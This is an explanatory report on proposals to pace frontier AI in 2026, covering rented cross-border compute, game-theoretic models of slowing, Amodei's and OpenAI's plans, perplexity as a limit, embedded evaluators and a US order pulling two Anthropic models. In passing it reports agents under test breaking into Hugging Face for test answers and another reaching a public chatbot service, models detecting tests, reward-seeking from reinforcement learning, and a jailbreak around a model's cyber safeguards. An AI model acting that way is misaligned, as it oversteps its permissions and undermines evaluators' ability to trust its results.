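# Pacing Frontier AI Across Borders: Rented Compute, Fine-Tuned Models and the Reach of Governments

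## Pacing, rented compute and the reach of governments

Pacing, in AI policy, means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop or deploy frontier models, without necessarily stopping them. Frontier models are AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for such a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As he describes it, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

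Pacing frontier AI is an international problem because the main input, compute, can be rented across borders. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. A company in one country can use chips in another over a network, and somebody in a third country can then train the finished model further. A government that wants to slow the work may have authority over the company but not the chips, or over the chips but not the company.

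### What there is to slow

A limit must apply to a specific act. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In 2026 the company slowed all three. In August it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In July it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because the model did not adhere closely enough to what users had authorized, according to CBS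 News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A company can also use a model to build the next one. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The full form, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI says nobody should pursue the fully autonomous form "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation that treated speed limits on self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier as separate principles.

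The effect of a delay depends heavily on which activity the government delays. If it delays only releases, the company can keep using its new model for research, so the public sees a slowdown even though the company's research continues as before. If it delays only new training runs, the company can use its existing models during the delay to improve the training method for the next run.

### From chips to users

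The research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, the unit compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s.

Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of a model's development, teaches it to predict text and other data. This takes a large body of data, a team of engineers and thousands of chips with fast connections between them. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would complete about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days.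 Five thousand would need 200 days to train the same model, so a cap on cluster size delays a run of a given size but does not prevent it.

Pretraining produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from those weights. It requires a copy of them, some examples or automatically graded tasks, and often far less compute than pretraining, although the reinforcement learning that frontier companies do at this stage has become a large undertaking.

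A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights and answer users' requests from its own or rented chips, which have to run for as long as the service does. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can run or fine-tune the model and nobody can recall the copies. Serving users takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and about half to serving its products. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator who counted only the final run would therefore miss most of the compute used to develop a model.

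### One rental and its governments

AI developers usually rent their compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Chinese developers rent heavily in Southeast Asia. In a hypothetical case, a US company designs 16,000 chips, and a firm headquartered in Singapore (the operator) buys them and installs them in a data center in Malaysia (the host country). A company whose ultimate parent is Chinese (the tenant) rents all of them for three years and trains a model.

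Malaysia's claim is based on territory. Its officials control building permits, power connections and customs, and its police can enter the site. No other government can stop the machines so directly. But the claim ends at the border, and the tenant can send two terabytes of weights abroad without moving any chips.

Two governments can claim jurisdiction based on where the companies are headquartered. Singapore can order the operator's directors to name their customers or end a contract, wherever the chips are. China can give orders to the tenant's parent company, and it keeps that authority whichever data center the tenant rents next. China also has administrative experience with this kind of oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing of models, built up over four years.

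The United States claims authority here because its export law continues to attach conditions to US-designed chips abroad, even when neither the building nor the companies are American. In May 2026 the Commerce Department stated that selling advanced chips to any firm with an ultimate parent in China required a license, wherever the firm was. Data centers already running such chips did not have to stop, as Pao reported in *Nvidia GPU crackdown hits China-linked Southeast Asia data centers* (2026). A November 2026 rule extended this requirement to rentals. Operators who go without a license face restrictions on future exports, according to ChinaTalk, so the threat matters much more to an operator who wants to expand than to one who is content with the chips it has.

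The remaining basis for regulating a tenant is access to a market, which requires no connection to the chips. If the tenant wants to sell its model in the European Union, the EU can set conditions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has made an Irish company responsible for its compliance with EU rules and a US company responsible for its compliance with California's. Such conditions can cover work done before the sale, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment during development as well as after deployment. But the EU does not have this leverage over a tenant that serves only customers in China.

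### Two states deciding whether to slow

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between slowing their AI companies and racing. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, where *w* is the value of racing while the other state slows.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, *w* |
| **A races** | *w*, 0 | 1, 1 |

When *w* is 4, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing if B slows, and 1 by racing and 0 by slowing if B races. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1, when they could each have got 3 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the position of both AI companies and countries.

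If *w* is 2, A still prefers to race if B races, but it does better by slowing if B slows. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A puts the probability that B will slow at *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow when *p* is above one half. For any *w* below 3, the threshold is 1/(4 − *w*). It is two-thirds when *w* is 2.5 and approaches 1 as *w* approaches 3.

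Which game the United States and China are in depends on what each believes about winning. An essay in Lawfare describes participants who expect the winner to "rule the world", a belief that raises *w*, while the danger of losing control of the AI lowers it. If a state alone at the frontier gains 5 when its systems stay under control and loses 5 when they do not, and *q* is the probability of losing control, then *w* is 5 − 10*q*, which drops below 3 once *q* passes 20 percent. Two governments with different estimates of *q* would therefore be playing different games. An accident would also hurt the other state, so the 0 in the table would fall too, and each state would want more assurance before slowing.

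Public statements don't settle whether this is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, mentions competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow alone, which exists in both games. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei should state whether a pause that included everyone relevant would be desirable. That is a fair demand, but a yes would fit both games, since slowing together beats racing together in each. The games differ in whether a state that was sure of the other's restraint would still rather race. If it would not, the game is one of assurance, and reliable checking might be enough for an agreement.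 In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement also has to make racing alone less attractive than restraint.

In *America First*, mtslive supposes that Chinese developers make progress largely by training on the outputs of US models. If so, slower progress on US models would slow China as well, and the United States might not need to wait for anyone else before slowing down. In the table, the US payoff for slowing alone would rise from 0 towards 3. Once it passed 1, and provided *w* was below 3, the United States would do better by slowing, whatever China did. The evidence for the premise is thin, consisting of a few posts and one researcher's rough estimate, and mtslive concedes that the essay is speculative. mtslive also credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that US ones have since adopted, which suggests that Chinese laboratories could make some progress without a leader to copy.

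### A host outside the agreement

Suppose countries A and B agree to slow frontier AI development, and each forbids large training runs on its own soil. A third country has chips but no frontier developer. A company in A can copy its code, data and the latest saved version of its half-trained model to a data center in the third country, continue the run on rented chips, and send the weights back to A at the end.

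The host gets most of the safety that A and B's restraint produces whether or not it joins them, so joining would cost it the rent it collects and gain it little. The agreement becomes less valuable to A and B as forbidden work moves abroad. If a share *m* of that work moves, their payoff from slowing together might fall from 3 to 3 − 2*m*. With *w* at 2, slowing together stops being better than racing alone once *m* reaches one half. Beyond that point, the host has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in A's or B's views.

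A host country can add computing capacity quickly. In early 2025 a speaker in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* put Malaysia's additions at around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Hosts may want leverage as well as rent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a region that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute.

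Whether training runs move abroad depends on how A and B write their limits. A ban that covers only runs within their territory gives companies a reason to move them. A ban on companies headquartered in A can apply wherever they operate. Conditions attached to the chips also bind the host country's own operators, as long as they want more chips.

### Who holds the compute

Nobody has an exact count of AI compute by country, and the available figures measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The other 18 percent or so is spread across all other countries, and some of it is in data centers that US companies own. Older shares of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China still circulate, as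 in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* in September. They match the shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describe the machines in one dataset from early 2025.

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Both omissions are large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and ChinaTalk estimates that rentals abroad supplied roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026.

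The five largest US developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. Google's roughly 5 million made up a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. The five developers therefore used less than a third of the world's AI compute, and a good part of the rest could in principle host a displaced training run.

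### Seeing, stopping, moving

A government's reach depends on who can see the activity, who can stop it, and where it could move. In the hypothetical rental, only the tenant knows what it is training. The operator knows the customer's name, the number of chips and the power they draw, and Malaysia can learn the same if it asks. The United States sees the chips leave but little after that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese firms use compute unless cloud companies must identify their customers. On-site inspectors would learn more by examining the hardware and questioning the staff, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes.

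The operator could stop the run within minutes by cutting off the tenant's access. Malaysia could order the operator to do so, Singapore could put pressure on the operator's directors, and China could instruct the tenant's parent company. The United States could refuse the next shipment of chips, but that would work only if the operator cared about losing it. To resume the run elsewhere, the tenant needs only its latest saved copy and another data center with enough chips. That data center might be in China or in a country that has signed no agreement. It might even be in Virginia, because the November rule, as ChinaTalk reads it, does not yet cover data centers inside the United States.

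## The AI companies' proposals for pacing in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which AI company employees signed in July, calls for an international effort, with US support, to build the tools for slowing AI development in case automated AI research outruns human control. It does not ask any company to slow down. The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

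The signatories agree on asking for tools, but their personal comments differ about what should follow. Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the US government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement, and wants to slow the race itself. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, hopes to capture the benefits of an intelligence explosion and wants tools to pace the riskiest capabilities. By early December, Pachocki and Kaplan were disagreeing in public about what such a tool should measure.

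### Amodei's three steps

Amodei saw little value in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, so extra time would have taught researchers little about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Today's models do misbehave, and Amodei thinks another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a group of OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents were looking for answers to their test.

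Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access to its staff and systems. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The level just below a full pause is a speed limit on AI self-improvement. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei compares that limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and places it at the very edge of what is possible.

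Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Rivals who agree to limit how fast they improve their products are restricting competition, whatever their motive. Infobae reports that Amodei concedes this is legally difficult and wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that the companies can talk. A US exemption would not bind competition authorities in other countries where these companies sell. The problem mostly disappears if a legislature sets the limit, because each company can then comply without an agreement with its rivals. In September, Amodei had already called regulation of all US frontier companies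 the most effective method, arguing that it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei outlined what such a law should contain. Diario TI describes his five principles in some detail:

- A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training the model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
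- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model could not help to develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
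- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggests CAISSI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, but proposes no values.

Most of this applies before release, so it would slow research inside the company as well.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei does propose a check on those officials, whose power to block would be subject to a defined administrative process, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes. How much that protects a company depends on a bill's rules on deadlines, evidence and appeals. The waiting period needs the most care, since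 an agency that could extend it repeatedly could hold up a company's research without formally blocking a model.

Critics also say that the plan favors incumbents. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden of the rules. When Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option to slow down, Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it also judged the company's leaders sincere. But Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which would spare most start-ups. A hold on the most capable models would also hurt the leader first, because followers could use the time to catch up.

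The objection is stronger for a challenger just behind the leaders. Much of the cost of audits and resident evaluators is the same for large and small companies, so it would be a heavier burden on the challenger. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's lobbying matches its public statements. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law, but an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Diario TI.

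### OpenAI's limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that evolving limits should apply to how smart AI becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

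Amodei's waiting period limits how fast models improve, but they can keep improving indefinitely provided developers wait each time. OpenAI's plan stops development at a threshold until somebody demonstrates the safeguards, however long that takes. Amodei's capability thresholds would work in much the same way.

The OpenAI plan is vaguer about enforcement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that it leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. OpenAI was more specific three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a yearly cap on the growth of AI capability, backed by an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Standards that companies set among themselves are also the agreements most exposed to competition law. Altman links the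 idea to the White House Accord, in which companies had already agreed to establish safety standards.

People who think that frontier development has to stop find both plans inadequate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said that the industry was gambling with people's lives. According to Infobae, Amodei's first essay makes nearly the same diagnosis but does not commit to slowing down alone. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

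The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of study is enough to make the next models safe, pacing allows enough time and a ban would sacrifice benefits needlessly. If nobody knows how to control systems more capable than people, a 90-day wait delays the problem by 90 days. OpenAI's limits partly address the second possibility, since they would act as a ban for as long as developers could not satisfy the condition. This requires a condition that a company cannot satisfy with paperwork alone, and the companies have not yet written one.

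### Caps, thresholds and waiting periods

A cap on training compute is the simplest limit to write down, but it could miss many recent models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, and many took far less, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. About 29,000 H100s could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. If the compute needed halves each year, a fixed cap permits twice as much effective training each year as the year before.

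Capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers, apply to the abilities people worry about, but those abilities are hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That may be too strong, but scores do depend on which tests the examiners choose and how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities, and tests become too easy as models improve. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Because an ability can be tested only once it exists, a regulator who wanted to block a training run before it started would have to rely on forecasts.

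A waiting period requires tracking dates and recording what each model was doing. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of models a year to each help build the next, and a 60-day wait at most six. This limit would matter most if automation cut the time per generation from months to weeks. But someone would still have to decide which models are "much more capable", which brings back the measurement problem, and older models could continue the research during the wait.

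It is also hard to check from outside. Satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but a data center training a successor model looks much like one answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express points out.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's preferred unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Software splits the text into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each one, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next:

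perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*)

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.83. The model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

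In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts the log perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that produced the mathematical results.

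The measure is useful for pacing because developers can track it during pretraining, before they know what the finished model can do. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects more chips as well as better algorithms, whether people or AI systems invented them.

Comparing different companies' models is harder, partly because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's negative logarithms add up to 250 over a passage of 1,000 bytes. If its software splits the passage into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.0. If it splits the passage into 200 longer tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.25, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by bytes instead, which removes the difference. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, a figure thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of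 Intelligence*. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokens and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test text.

That text is OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check the results. A company trying to stay within a limit would also want its score to look worse, and could leave text resembling the test out of pretraining and add it at a later stage. Kaplan warns of this kind of manipulation in general terms, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are held to it.

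### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that pretraining loss is a poor limit on its own, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable and leave the loss unchanged. He compared the loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 reports these values for OpenAI's models:

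| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

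This happens because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token in ordinary text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing a task. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 5 percent of its attempts. Reinforcement learning makes the successful approaches more likely, and after enough practice the model might succeed 80 percent of the time. The model is then far more useful, but it was not trained to predict the test text better. Developers also measure the loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts. Reasoning adds to the effect, since a model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that it could not answer immediately.

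Pachocki had already pointed out this weakness, and OpenAI's own history suggests it is a large one. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have reflected very little of the progress in between.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach a model to aim for a high score rather than do the task as intended. Anthropic's automated tests found less misalignment in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

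His figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other evaluations. Pretraining has also been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a falling loss could signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Kaplan would rather combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a record of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. Perplexity could be added to these measures without replacing any of them.

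### Evaluators inside the company

Someone has to check the numbers, whichever unit governments or companies choose. In September Amodei proposed that evaluators from organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, should have desks, badges and company computers, and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk teams. They would be able to talk to employees directly and publish without editorial control by the company. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Amodei based the proposal on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

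Evaluators with that access could learn from computing logs when pretraining began and how many chips it used. They could run a perplexity test themselves, on text the developer had never seen, and check records of which models were used on which projects during a waiting period. They could examine the training process as well as the finished model. Their access is to the company rather than to a particular data center, so it should make little difference whether the chips are in Virginia or Malaysia.

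They would still struggle with work that a company hid from them and with research that advances both safety and capability. They can vouch only for companies that give them access.

Evaluators have had less access than the proposal calls for. METR began assessing Anthropic after an agreement in October and found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A pacing regime would need this kind of information, but Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons. thezvi credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them an employee's full access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

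Evaluators may also lack independence from the AI companies. The American Conservative alleges that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are good reasons for a government to license the evaluators, as Amodei proposes for testing organizations, and perhaps to pay them, though they don't show that any finding was wrong.

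### What the companies did alone

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. It put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and may wait longer. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei admits this is much less than he wants the law to require.

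Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can confirm the dates. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, and concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real. According to thezvi, the prospectus also warned that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

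OpenAI's pauses were shorter and more closely tied to problems. In August it announced a two-week hold on reinforcement learning, Axios reported. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, at what it calls a real competitive cost. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, connects that pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. Brockman has also said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

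AI companies kept releasing models throughout this period, so users would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

How much a six-week delay matters depends on the developer's lead. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another US company, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The leads are Amodei's estimates, and the company he runs has an interest in the delay looking harmful.

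If a law made every US company wait, none would lose much ground to domestic rivals, but they could all still lose ground to Chinese companies. A 90-day wait could use up as much as half of a six-month lead in a single model generation. The loss would be smaller if research continued with older models, but it would recur with each new model. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centers abroad.

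The New Indian Express doubts that this would settle the matter. It cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

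## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The department had no AI statute to rely on, so it used export-control law. The models became available again on July 1. The episode is the clearest case so far of one government stopping a frontier release.

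### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could show the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts had set that limit at 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the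 partners get the model.

Trump's order states that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The letter of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

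Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. He forbade the company to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*).

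Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described Fable as a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 around its safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence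 of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic later tested the report's findings on other models. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, the shutdown did not take any capability away from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government never published evidence of a more specific threat.

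### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

He cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither explains a ban on every foreigner, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls "without precedent".

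It is also doubtful that answering a prompt from a person abroad counts as an export, because the weights never leave the servers. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country only if the exporter "releases" technology or source code. Commerce had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

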